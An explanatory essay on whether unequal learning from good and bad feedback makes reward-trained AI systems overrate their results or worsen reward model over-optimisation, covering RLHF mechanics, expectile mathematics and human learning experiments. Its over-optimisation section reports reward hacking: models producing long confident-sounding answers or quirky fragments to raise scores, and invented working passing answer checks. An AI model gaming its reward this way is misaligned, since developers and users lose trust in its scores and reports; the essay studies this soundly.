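# Unequal learning from good and bad feedback: does it make reward-trained AI overrate its own results, and does it worsen reward model over-optimisation?

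## The question and the ideas it rests on

Asymmetric learning gives unequal weight to good and bad surprises. Psychologists study it as a possible cause of the optimism bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely good events are and underestimate how likely bad ones are. People may develop this bias because they revise their beliefs further after good news than after bad. Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, reported the same imbalance in a simple task of choosing between symbols for small sums of money, which suggests that the cause may be more basic than how people think about their futures.

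Developers also use reward to train the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. In one stage of training, a program scores a model's responses and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Does such training make an AI system overrate its own results, as unequal learning may do in people? And does unequal learning worsen over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising but the work stops improving? The answers matter to developers, who use the score to judge whether training is going well, and to anyone who gives an agent a task and needs to know how likely it is to succeed. But the comparison between people and AI systems is loose until we specify what is learning, what it learns from, and what it would mean for it to overrate something.

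### Learning from surprise

The simplest account of learning from reward keeps one number for each option. This is the value estimate V, the reward that the learner currently expects the option to bring. When a choice brings a reward r, the learner computes the prediction error, r − V, which is positive if things went better than expected and negative if they went worse. The learner then moves the estimate by a fraction *a* of that error. The fraction is the learning rate, and the whole rule fits on one line:

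V becomes V + *a*(r − V)

Suppose the estimate is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2 and the option gives a reward of 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so the estimate rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, to 0.6. If the reward had been 0, the estimate would have fallen by the same amount, to 0.4. Rearranging the rule gives (1 − *a*)V + *a*r, a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest reward, so a learner with a high learning rate adapts quickly to new rewards and soon forgets older ones.

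Several fields use this rule. Psychologists know it as the Rescorla–Wagner model. *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* applies it to animals choosing between feeding options. *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, gives a version that replaces r with the total reward that follows a situation. This shared rule is the main reason to think that a finding about people could be relevant to machines.

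Asymmetric learning uses one learning rate for positive prediction errors and another for negative ones. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after a reward of 1 but falls only to 0.45 after a reward of 0. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* calls learning "optimistic" when the positive rate is higher, "pessimistic" when the negative rate is higher and "realistic" when the two are equal.

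Even without unequal learning rates, a learner may have a high estimate because it started with one. The feeding model in *Evolution of behavioral flexibility and the forming and breaking of habits* allows starting values above any reward the environment gives, to make the animal explore. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* fits a separate parameter for any bias already present when the task begins. If the learner rarely tries an option, its high first estimate will last a long time. We can therefore infer little about learning rates from a high estimate alone.

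### How reward trains a language model

A language model is a policy and keeps no such list of options and values. For any prompt, it gives each possible response a probability, and it generates text by drawing from that distribution. Reward-based training changes the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard loop, which starts from a model that has already learned to predict text and follow instructions.

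The loop begins with a prompt from a dataset, and the policy samples one or more responses to it. In the basic set-up, the response does not affect which prompt comes next, and the score applies to the response as a whole.

Scoring comes next. No program can check clarity or helpfulness, so for qualities like these developers use a reward model, a network that they fit to human or AI preferences. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The fitting procedure then adjusts the network until the difference between its two scores predicts the pick. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

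1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. A response that scores one point above its rival should win about 73% of the time. Only the difference counts: scores of 2 and 1 give exactly the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101. A reward-model score thus has no natural zero, and nobody can call a single score too high without a second measure on the same scale. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, used about 33,000 prompts to fit the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed.

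In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can score the output instead. It compares the final answer with a known one, or runs the program against a set of tests, and typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the problem is to add up the primes below 20, an answer of 77 earns 1 regardless of the working.

The algorithm then subtracts a baseline from each score to get the advantage, which plays much the same role as the prediction error in the one-line rule. It adjusts the network's weights to make a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which developers used for the early chat models, gets the baseline from a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict the reward that the policy will obtain. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular choice for reasoning models, has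 no critic and uses the average score of several responses to the same prompt. If one response in four passes the check, the average is 0.25, so the successful response has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Standard GRPO then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

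The parallel with the human learner becomes weaker at this step, because the one-line rule changes V, an estimate of reward, whereas the language-model algorithm changes the probability of a response. The critic is the closest equivalent to V, but many training runs don't use one.

The last element of the loop is a brake. Developers keep a frozen copy of the starting model and measure how far the policy has moved away from it. Their measure is the KL divergence: they draw responses from the trained policy, take the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the trained policy and its probability under the starting model, and average the results. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. A response that has become twice as likely contributes the logarithm of 2, about 0.69, to the average. Training then aims to maximise

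average reward − β × KL divergence

where the number β sets how hard the brake presses. It presses hardest on responses that the starting model would almost never have produced. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped this penalty, according to Lambert, because they wanted the policy to explore more in longer training runs and because automatic checks seemed less open to over-optimisation.

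After each update, the changed policy generates new responses and the loop repeats. A run may go through thousands of batches or more, and the responses drift further from the data developers used to train the reward model.

### When a better score stops meaning better work

Training maximises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for something developers care about more but cannot measure at every step, such as the considered judgement of the people who will use the model. The better measure is called the gold reward. Over-optimisation means optimising the proxy so far that the gold reward stalls or falls while the proxy keeps rising. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), both usually improve together for a while before this happens.

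Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model has become better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy is not quite the right target. A chatbot may learn to give long, confident-sounding answers that score well but don't help anyone. It may even learn to repeat rare fragments of text that raise the score because of a quirk in the reward model.

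*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) sets out one common explanation for why a reward model would score such responses highly. Training keeps presenting the reward model with responses unlike any in its preference data, and it may give some poor ones high scores. Training then favours those responses. A simpler explanation is selection. Suppose a reward model scores ten equally good responses and its errors cancel out across the ten. Training favours the responses with the highest scores, which are the ones with the largest errors in their favour, so their average score overstates their quality. This happens even though the reward model has no overall bias and the algorithm treats good and bad feedback alike. Neither explanation involves asymmetric learning, so anyone who holds that it worsens over-optimisation has to show an effect beyond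 that of selection.

Researchers disagree about how far automatic checks avoid over-optimisation. Lambert regards models as robust to it where a program can verify the answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) objects that a check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same reward as a sound proof. Both positions seem defensible because they assume different goals. The check is close to a gold reward if developers want only correct answers, but it remains a proxy if they also want honest reasoning.

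### Three meanings of "overrating"

Saying that an AI system overrates its own results could mean that its internal value estimate is higher than the true average reward. This is the error one would look for in a person who learns more from good surprises than from bad ones. In a language model, one can test for it by comparing the critic's prediction with the average reward that the same policy then receives.

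It could also mean that a reward model scores the responses that training selects above their true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this sense when it treats the gap between proxy and gold scores as the amount by which actual reward falls short of predicted reward. Reward-model scores have no natural zero, so comparing the two requires a common scale, such as one that measures each score from its value at the start of training.

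In everyday use, an AI that "overrates its own results" is probably one that states a chance of success higher than its actual success rate. A model that gives itself an 80% chance on each of a hundred tasks and completes sixty of them is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The policy generates the stated figure like any other text, and nothing in the training loop requires that figure to be consistent with the output of the critic or the reward model.

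A single system can have one of these errors without the others. Suppose a coding agent's critic predicts that 70% of its programs will pass the tests, and 70% do. The critic's value estimate is exact. If the tests miss many faults and only half of the programs work, the test score overstates quality by 20 percentage points, but the value estimate is still exact because the critic predicts only the score. A reward model could overstate quality in the same way. If a user asks the agent beforehand how likely its program is to work, it might answer 90% or 30%, depending on what it has learned to write about itself.

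So each kind of overrating needs its own evidence, and a finding about one carries over to another only with an argument for the link, which can be hard to make. For example, a critic that predicts too much reward sets the baseline too high, which lowers the advantage of every response, so the algorithm treats decent responses as worse than expected. It is not obvious why that should lead the agent to state higher chances of success. Even in people, the link from unequal updating to optimism is partly an inference. Lefebvre and colleagues write that unequal updating "could, in principle, generate and sustain" the optimism bias, and *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* describes the same link as an assumption of its model.

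### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can work out mathematically where the estimate of a learner with two learning rates will settle, and where in a network's training an unequal weighting could enter. Experiments are needed to tell whether any real learner follows such a rule. In experiments with people, researchers fit models with one learning rate and with two to participants' choices and see which fits better. This comparison can detect an imbalance if researchers can rule out other habits that produce similar patterns of choices, such as perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its outcome.

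Researchers can run much the same experiment on a language model by listing past outcomes in the prompt. The network's weights stay fixed, so the results are about in-context learning, which is how a model adapts to its prompt. They don't show what reward does during training. To test that directly, researchers vary how much successes and failures count in training and compare the resulting models. These experiments can show cause and effect, at least for the models and tasks tested.

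Experiments on over-optimisation track the proxy and gold rewards as a policy moves away from its starting point. Here, they mainly help show whether the two rewards diverge even when nobody has introduced an unequal weighting. Measurements of released models compare predicted success with actual success. They are the most direct evidence on overconfidence in the systems people use, but a released model has been through so many stages of training that the size of its error seldom identifies the cause.

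## Mathematics: the estimate a learner settles on when good and bad surprises count unequally

A learner with fixed learning rates never stops revising its estimate, because each new reward moves it up or down. But at a certain level, the rises and falls cancel out on average. If good surprises count for more than bad ones, this level is above the true average reward, by an amount we can calculate with simple algebra.

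### Where the estimate comes to rest

Suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the learner tries it again and again. Let *a*₊ be the learning rate for positive prediction errors and *a*₋ the rate for negative ones. If the option pays, the estimate V rises by *a*₊(1 − V). If it doesn't, V falls by *a*₋V. Weighting each change by its probability gives the average change per trial:

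p × *a*₊(1 − V) − (1 − p) × *a*₋V

At the resting point V* this is zero, so

V* = *a*₊p / (*a*₊p + *a*₋(1 − p))

With equal rates the formula reduces to V* = p, and the learner is right on average. Rates of 0.36 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones, which come from an experiment with people, make the estimate too high. For an option that gives a reward a quarter of the time, the numerator is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.22 × 0.75 = 0.255, so the estimate settles at about 0.35. For an option that gives a reward three quarters of the time, it settles at about 0.83.

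| True chance of reward | Resting estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | +0.03 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | +0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.62 | +0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | +0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | +0.02 |

The error is largest for options that give a reward about half the time, but as a proportion of the true probability it is largest for options that rarely do. This is because the learner's estimated odds of a reward are the true odds multiplied by *a*₊/*a*₋, here about 1.64. True odds of 1 to 3 (a probability of 0.25) become 1.64 to 3 (0.35).

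Under that rule, the resting point depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) find the same for a somewhat richer model in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*. Rates of 0.036 and 0.022 therefore lead to the same resting points as rates ten times larger, but the estimate approaches them more slowly and fluctuates less around them. When p is 0.25, the average gap between the estimate and its resting point closes by about 26% per trial with the larger rates and by 2.6% with the smaller ones.

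More experience does not remove this error, as it would if the learner had merely started with too high an estimate. Even if a learner with unequal rates started at the correct value, 0.25, its estimate would rise to 0.35 as rewards came in.

### Expectiles

Rewards often take more than two values. The resting point is then the number v at which

*a*₊ × average overshoot = *a*₋ × average shortfall

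The overshoot is the amount by which a reward exceeds v, or zero if the reward is lower, and the shortfall is the amount by which it falls below v, or zero if the reward is higher. Statisticians call the v that balances the weighted average overshoot and shortfall an expectile. With equal weights, it is the mean. It moves towards the best possible reward as the weight on overshoot grows, and towards the worst as that weight shrinks.

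The expectile can also be defined without learning rates. The mean of a set of rewards is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. The expectile is the number with the smallest average when each squared distance is multiplied by *a*₊ for rewards above the number and by *a*₋ for rewards below it. The econometricians Newey and Powell introduced this method in 1987 as asymmetric least squares. Developers can train a neural network on the same weighted loss, so a network can acquire the bias even with a single learning rate.

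Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the learner's estimate converges to this value with probability 1 under three conditions. The rewards must lie within fixed bounds. They must be independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. And the learner's steps must shrink slowly enough for their sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of their squares to be finite. The infinite sum lets the estimate recover from any starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the fluctuations die out.

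Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the condition on step size. With equal weights, they give the plain average of all rewards so far, which is about as good an estimate as a learner can make when rewards are stable. With unequal weights, the same steps make the estimate converge to the expectile. The unequal weights therefore cause the error even when the learner doesn't overreact to recent rewards.

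Bellini and colleagues wrote about disappointment in human decisions, mostly in people for whom bad surprises weigh more, but one of their results also helps with the optimistic case. They show that an expectile equals an ordinary average taken after distorting the odds of doing better or worse than the estimate. The optimistic learner above therefore values every gamble as an unbiased learner would if the odds of beating the estimate were 1.64 times as high. Anyone who sees only the final valuations can't tell whether the learner updates unequally or holds inflated beliefs about its chances.

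### Which errors change a choice

An inflated estimate need not lead to a bad decision. Among options whose reward is either 1 or 0, V* always rises with p, so the learner still ranks them correctly. It overrates both the 0.25 option and the 0.75 option but still prefers the 0.75 option. The ranking also stays correct for more complicated rewards, as long as one option is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given reward level.

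The ranking can fail when one option's outcomes are more spread out than another's. A sure reward soon stops producing surprises, because the estimate converges on it, and the unequal rates then have no effect. A gamble keeps producing surprises. Suppose the learner with rates of 0.36 and 0.22 can have a sure 0.30 or a one-in-four chance of 1. It learns the sure reward correctly but settles on 0.35 for the gamble, so it takes the gamble and receives 0.05 less reward per choice on average. The same learner would value a sure 0.50 and a 38% chance of 1 about equally.

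For gambles of the same shape, this inflation is proportional to the spread, because adding a constant to every reward adds the same constant to the expectile, and doubling every reward doubles the expectile. A coin toss between 0.4 and 0.6 has a mean of 0.5, and the learner values it at 0.524. A toss between 0 and 1 has the same mean but five times the spread, so the inflation is five times as large and the learner values it at 0.62.

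If asymmetric learning raised the score of every response to a prompt by the same amount, it would not worsen over-optimisation. Training would favour the same responses, because the algorithm measures each score against a baseline. To steer training towards worse responses, asymmetric learning would have to raise some scores more than others. Mathematically, this is most likely for responses whose outcomes or ratings vary most.

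People who prefer a gamble to a sure reward with the same average are called risk-seeking, and those who prefer the sure reward are called risk-averse. Control engineers have deliberately given good and bad surprises unequal weights to make machines more or less tolerant of variable outcomes. *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain* (Niv, Edlund and colleagues, 2012) tested whether a model with such weights describes human learning. Sixteen participants learned by trial and error what several coloured slot machines paid. One always paid 20 cents, and another paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. Most participants preferred the sure 20 cents, and a few preferred the gamble.

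The researchers then fitted two learning rates to each person's choices. The more a person's negative rate exceeded the positive one, the more often that person chose the sure option, with a correlation of 0.90. This correlation somewhat overstates the support for the theory, because the rates came from the same choices they were meant to explain. A more informative test is the comparison with a model that had one learning rate but could value 40 cents at more or less than twice as much as 20 cents. The two-rate model fitted better for 15 of the 16 participants. It also implies that most of them learned more from bad surprises than from good ones, so we can't expect optimism from the mathematics of unequal learning alone.

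### When unequal rates help

Few learners always pick the option with the highest estimate. If their choices are partly random, a wider gap between two estimates makes them less likely to pick the worse option, so an error in the estimates can affect how well they do even if it leaves the ranking intact.

Cazé and van der Meer (2010), in *Adaptive properties of differential learning rates for positive and negative outcomes*, compared simulated learners on choices between two options. The learner with the higher positive rate did best when the reward probabilities were 0.1 and 0.2, and the one with the higher negative rate did best when they were 0.8 and 0.9. The resting-point formula explains this difference. With a positive rate of 0.36 and a negative rate of 0.22, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 lead to estimates of 0.15 and 0.29, which widens the gap from 0.10 to about 0.14. Probabilities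 of 0.8 and 0.9 lead to estimates of 0.87 and 0.94, which narrows the gap to 0.07. Swapping the two rates narrows the first gap and widens the second.

If people's learning were tuned to exploit this, they would become more pessimistic in generous environments. Gershman (2015), in *Do Learning Rates Adapt to the Distribution of Rewards?*, tested this in a series of experiments and found little sign of it. The imbalance between learning rates hardly changed with the average reward, and the negative learning rate was usually higher.

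Unequal learning rates can help in more situations if the learner also sees the reward it would have got from the option it rejected. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated learners that gave extra weight to any outcome favouring the choice they had made, whether good news about the chosen option or bad news about the other. When choices were noisy, these learners earned 1.6% to 5.5% more reward than learners that averaged all past rewards. Without noise, averaging was slightly better.

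The benefit has a limit, because a large enough imbalance can keep a learner that starts out preferring the worse option from correcting its mistake. For a learner that always picks the option with the higher estimate, the threshold depends on the two options' reward probabilities. With probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35, the larger learning rate must be about 1.86 times the smaller for the mistake to persist. With 0.55 and 0.45, a ratio of 1.22 is enough, so the running example's ratio of 1.64 would exceed the threshold.

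Homma and Takezawa (2024), in *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, simulated how natural selection would shape the two learning rates. Each agent faced four tasks, each with a safer and a riskier option, and agents that collected more reward left more offspring. On average, the positive rate evolved to be higher than the negative rate if the riskier option paid better in at least one of the four tasks, and lower if the safer option paid better in all of them. Biased estimates can therefore be part of a good strategy, and don't on their own show that a learner is choosing badly.

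### Many unequal learners together

A system can contain optimistic learners without being optimistic overall. In distributional reinforcement learning, many learners learn from the same rewards but weight good and bad surprises differently. In the version with two learning rates, each learner settles on a different expectile. Suppose three learners have positive rates that are 0.25, 1 and 4 times their negative rates. For an option that pays 1 a quarter of the time, their estimates settle at 0.08, 0.25 and 0.57. For an option that always pays 0.25, all three settle at 0.25. The spread of the estimates shows how variable the reward is, which a single average could not do, and with enough learners the set of estimates describes the whole distribution.

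Whether the whole system is optimistic depends on how it combines these estimates. The middle learner's estimate is the true mean, 0.25. The average of all three is 0.30 because the reward is lopsided, even though the optimist and the pessimist have exactly opposite ratios. *DROP* (Kobayashi, 2024) uses the centre of such a group to train a policy on simulated control tasks. In those tests, learners with a simple pair of rates made training unstable, and a smoother way of weighting surprises worked much better.

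Brains may do something similar. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports that individual neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, differ consistently in how fast they learn from good and bad surprises. Neurons that learn more from good surprises also tend to predict higher values. So finding one cell, or one part of an artificial network, that learns more from good surprises does not by itself show that the animal or the network overrates anything.

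### Options the learner stops trying

The convergence theorem applies to a learner that keeps receiving rewards from the same option. Most learners, however, choose what to try and tend to avoid options that have gone badly. This avoidance pushes their estimates down even when the two learning rates are equal, which psychologists call the hot stove effect.

Suppose a learner knows that one option always pays 20 cents, and starts with the same estimate for a gamble that pays 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. It uses a learning rate of 0.5 for both good and bad surprises, always picks the option with the higher estimate, and tries the gamble first. If it loses, its estimate for the gamble drops to 10 cents and it switches permanently to the sure 20 cents. If it wins, the estimate rises to 30 cents and it tries again, but a loss on the second try lowers the estimate to 15 cents. The estimate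 stays below 40 cents however many wins come first, so the first loss halves it to less than 20 cents and the learner stops gambling. The learner therefore always ends up underrating the gamble, with a final estimate of about 13 cents on average.

Rates of 0.36 and 0.22 weaken this effect but do not prevent it. After one early win, the gamble's estimate can stay above 20 despite a loss. But three losses in a row will bring any estimate below 20, and such a run will eventually occur. Even an optimistic learner ends up with too low an estimate if it never tries the gamble again. It reaches its inflated resting point only if something, such as randomness in its choices, makes it return to the gamble. Niv and colleagues included trials with only one machine on offer partly for this reason.

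Selective sampling pushes a learner's estimates down, whereas selecting for high scores inflates a proxy reward. A learner that overrates an option keeps choosing it, and the rewards that follow correct the estimate. If it underrates the option, it avoids it and learns nothing more about it. A reward model that stays fixed during policy training gets no such correction, so it gives a poor response the same inflated score however often the policy produces it.

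Evidence that selective sampling leaves people with lasting false beliefs is mixed. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had participants draw balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers arranged the first 16 draws so that 12 came from one bag and 4 from the other, which was meant to make the bags seem different. Participants then chose freely. The 300 participants drawing for gains showed no lasting bias. In a second experiment, participants trying to avoid losses showed signs of one in both their choices and their stated estimates.

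Overestimates and underestimates are not equally useful for inferring learning rates from choices. Someone who avoids a gamble may learn more from bad surprises than from good ones, or may have stopped trying it after early bad luck. This selective sampling can't explain a consistent preference for a gamble over a sure reward with the same average. Learning more from good surprises can, but so can a taste for large prizes or a habit of repeating earlier choices.

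## Experiments with people: how firm is the finding?

Researchers can't observe learning rates directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that make a simple learning model best match a participant's choices. The claim that people learn more from good surprises than from bad ones therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and critics have mostly objected to what the models leave out.

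### Fifty cents or nothing

Lefebvre and colleagues repeatedly asked participants to choose between two abstract symbols. Each symbol paid 50 euro cents with a fixed probability of 25% or 75%, which participants had to learn by trial and error. Each of the four pairs of symbols appeared 24 times. Two pairs contained a 25% symbol and a 75% symbol, one contained two 25% symbols, and one contained two 75% symbols. In the first experiment, 50 people did this in a brain scanner, and an unlucky choice paid nothing. In the second, 35 people took part, and an unlucky choice cost them 50 cents.

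The researchers fitted the one-line learning rule to each person's choices, once with a single learning rate and once with separate rates for good and bad surprises. Both versions assumed that people usually, but not always, pick the symbol with the higher estimate. An extra parameter can never worsen the best fit, so the researchers compared the versions on a score that penalises each added parameter. On average, the version with two rates did better in both experiments. The mean rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones in the first experiment, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. The imbalance remained when bad outcomes were real losses, so it can't have arisen only because winning nothing is too mild an outcome to learn from.

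These averages combine two groups that learned differently. In the first experiment, two rates described only 25 of the 50 participants better than one rate did. Those 25 had mean rates of 0.27 for good surprises and 0.04 for bad ones, while the other 25 had nearly equal rates of 0.45 and 0.41. The optimistic half almost ignored bad outcomes but did not react unusually strongly to good ones. By the resting-point formula, a learner with rates of 0.27 and 0.04 would eventually value a 25% symbol as if it paid 69% of the time, while one with rates of 0.45 and 0.41 would value it as if it paid 27% of the time.

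When both symbols paid 25% of the time, the optimistic half of participants chose their favourite on 73% of trials, and the other half chose theirs on 62%. But when one symbol was better, the two halves chose it about equally often (78% and 74% of trials). The scans showed stronger responses to prediction errors in the optimistic half, in brain regions that process reward. However, every payment in this task was a good surprise and every missed payment a bad one, so the scans can't show whether the brain was responding to the surprise or to the money.

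### Good news about one's own choice

Lefebvre and colleagues could not tell whether people were favouring good news in general or news that confirmed their choice. When participants see only what their own choice paid, any good result also confirms that choice. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, told the two apart by also showing what the rejected symbol would have paid. People who favour good news in general should learn more from a good result for either symbol, whereas those who favour confirming news should learn more from a *bad* result for the symbol they rejected.

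The 20 participants who saw both results followed the second pattern, learning more from good surprises about the chosen symbol and from bad surprises about the rejected one. A model with one learning rate for all confirming outcomes and another for all disconfirming ones did better than a model with four separate rates, after adjusting for the number of parameters. Another 20 participants, who saw only the result of their own choice, again learned more from good surprises.

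This changes what the finding implies about overrating, because a learner with a confirmation bias overvalues the options it chooses and undervalues those it rejects. It exaggerates how much better its choices are than the alternatives, but it does not inflate all its estimates.

Chambon, Théro and colleagues (2020), in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias*, then tested whether the choice itself matters. They ran four experiments with 20 to 30 participants each, some of which mixed free choices with trials in which participants only watched the outcome of someone else's choice. The confirmation bias appeared only for free choices. It did not depend on how common rewards were, or on whether participants selected an option by pressing a button or by not pressing it. If people simply learned more easily from good news, they should have shown the bias when they only watched, too.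 But a habit of repeating one's own choices might also disappear when someone else is choosing, so this result doesn't settle what causes the bias.

### From learning rates to confidence

Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, reviewed this work and argued that the same imbalance generally appears across tasks and species. They concluded that the imbalance makes people too optimistic about their chances of choosing correctly, and therefore about the rewards they will receive. Fitted learning rates alone can't show that people are too optimistic, so researchers also have to ask them how confident they are.

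Salem-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes*, analysed several experiments in which participants made choices like those above and also judged how likely each choice was to be correct. Participants tended to overestimate that likelihood, even though they could have used the feedback they received after every trial to correct themselves. They were also more confident when pursuing gains than when avoiding losses.

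The researchers propose that confirmatory learning raises the estimated value of the options people choose, and that people then rely too heavily on that value when they judge their confidence. Whether a choice is correct depends on how the chosen option compares with the alternative, so confidence based mainly on the chosen option's value will be too high whenever that value is high. The learning parameters fitted to each person's choices predicted how biased that person's confidence was, which supports this explanation.

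This is the closest the human evidence comes to linking unequal learning with overconfidence. But the link is a correlation between people, and one of the two measures is a fitted learning rate. If some other habit looks like unequal learning in the fits, that habit may be what correlates with overconfidence.

### Repeating a choice out of habit

Critics worry most about perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice out of habit. Suppose a person learns equally from good and bad surprises, with a learning rate of 0.3, and values symbol A at 0.6 and symbol B at 0.5. The person picks A and gets nothing, so their estimate for A drops to 0.42. B now looks better, but they pick A again out of habit. A model that leaves out habit can be fitted to this choice only through the estimates. A learning rate of 0.05 for bad surprises would fit, because A would then have dropped only to 0.57, still above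 B. Many choices like this produce a low fitted learning rate for bad surprises, which makes the person look optimistic.

In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) built a model that allows for both processes. For each option, the model keeps a value estimate and a choice trace, which is a record of recent choices. Each time a person picks an option, its trace moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1, and the other option's trace moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. If the fraction is 0.3, picking the same option three times in a row raises its trace from 0 to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.66. The model favours the option with the larger trace, to a degree that varies from person to person.

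They first tested the model on simulated learners whose true learning rates they knew. When the learners had equal rates and a strong habit, fitting a model without habit wrongly gave unequal rates. Conversely, when the learners had unequal rates and no habit, fitting a model with habit but only one learning rate wrongly showed a habit. The combined model identified both kinds of learner correctly.

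Sugawara and Katahira then ran a version of the symbol task online with 143 people, who did it both with and without seeing the rejected symbol's result. The model reproduced the earlier findings in both conditions when it had no habit term, but the difference between the learning rates disappeared in both when they added the choice trace. Some of the bias remained when the trace covered only the most recent choice, as in the perseveration model that Palminteri and colleagues had already compared with their own.

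They also reanalysed two older datasets. In the data of Palminteri and colleagues, the bias disappeared for participants who saw only the result of the option they chose, and was weak for those who also saw the result of the other option. In the slot-machine data of Niv and colleagues, the imbalance was unchanged. Most of those participants had learned more from *bad* surprises, so the only clear imbalance left after the reanalysis was towards pessimistic learning.

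### A smaller bias after correction

Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, replied with a larger reanalysis of nine experiments from studies on both sides of the dispute, with 363 participants and about 126,000 trials. Adding a gradual habit term significantly reduced the estimated bias, but it stayed significantly above zero in most experiments and in all nine combined.

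This reply relies on the combined model to separate the two processes correctly. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, showed that it often doesn't. For each participant in ten experiments from the same literature, they fitted a model with equal learning rates and a habit, and used it to simulate 1,001 sets of choices. They then fitted the combined model to the simulated choices. It found a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment, which had to be false because the simulated learners had equal learning rates.

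Part of the error came from the usual fitting method, which assumes that a person's habit is probably weak. This assumption pulls the estimate of the habit towards zero, and the leftover repetition then shows up as unequal learning rates. Dropping the assumption reduced the false bias but did not remove it, because the experiments were too short. In simulations of one common design, the false bias became undetectable only at about 7,000 trials per person, while typical experiments have 200 to 400.

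Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore tested whether the measured bias is greater than the false bias that equal learning rates plus habit would produce in the same experiment, rather than whether it is greater than zero. They ran the test on the plain difference between the two learning rates and on the normalised difference, which is the plain difference divided by the sum of the rates.

| Experiment | Participants | Results shown | Plain difference | Normalised difference |
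|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lefebvre, first | 50 | Chosen option | Significant | Significant |
| Lefebvre, second | 35 | Chosen option | Significant | Not significant |
| Palminteri, first | 20 | Chosen option | Not significant | Not significant |
| Palminteri, second | 20 | Both options | Significant | Significant |
| Chambon, first | 24 | Chosen option | Not significant | Significant |
| Chambon, second | 24 | Both options | Significant | Not significant |
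| Chambon, third | 30 | Chosen option | Not significant | Not significant |
| Chambon, fourth | 20 | Chosen option | Significant | Significant |
| Sugawara, first | 143 | Chosen option | Not significant | Not significant |
| Sugawara, second | 143 | Both options | Not significant | Not significant |

Only three of the ten experiments pass on both measures. Across all ten, however, the average bias is clearly larger than habit would produce, with the confirming rate about 0.1 above the disconfirming one. The two experiments with by far the most participants had the best chance of detecting a real effect but show none, which is a little troubling. The pooled result weights every experiment equally, so a group of 20 has as much influence as a group of 143. A modest bias in some people, under some conditions, seems to fit these results better than a universal bias or none.

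The new analysis also weakens earlier behavioural evidence. Lefebvre and colleagues had treated a strong preference between two equally good symbols as a sign of optimistic learning, visible without fitting a model. Vidal-Perez and colleagues' simulated learners developed such preferences even though they learned equally from good and bad feedback, because they had a habit of repeating their choices. They were also slow to switch after the better and worse options swapped places, another supposed sign of unequal learning.

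### Learning that slows down

People also stick with a choice for reasons other than habit. *Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) shows that the standard method measures a bias even in a learner that treats all evidence correctly.

This learner starts by treating every possible reward probability as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. After *s* rewards in *n* tries, its estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Writing this update as the one-line rule gives a learning rate of 1/(*n* + 3) for the next outcome, whether the surprise is good or bad. The first outcome moves the estimate by a third of the prediction error. After 20 outcomes, the next one moves it by 1/23 of the error, or about 4%.

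By the end of a block of 24 trials, a Bayesian learner has seen so much evidence that one bad result rarely changes its choice. A model with fixed learning rates can't represent this slowdown in learning. It can still fit the rare switching by giving confirming outcomes more weight, which drives the estimates for the two options so far apart that a single result can't reverse their order. When Godara fitted fixed rates to the choices of simulated Bayesian learners, the fitted rates showed the same confirmation bias that researchers had reported in people.

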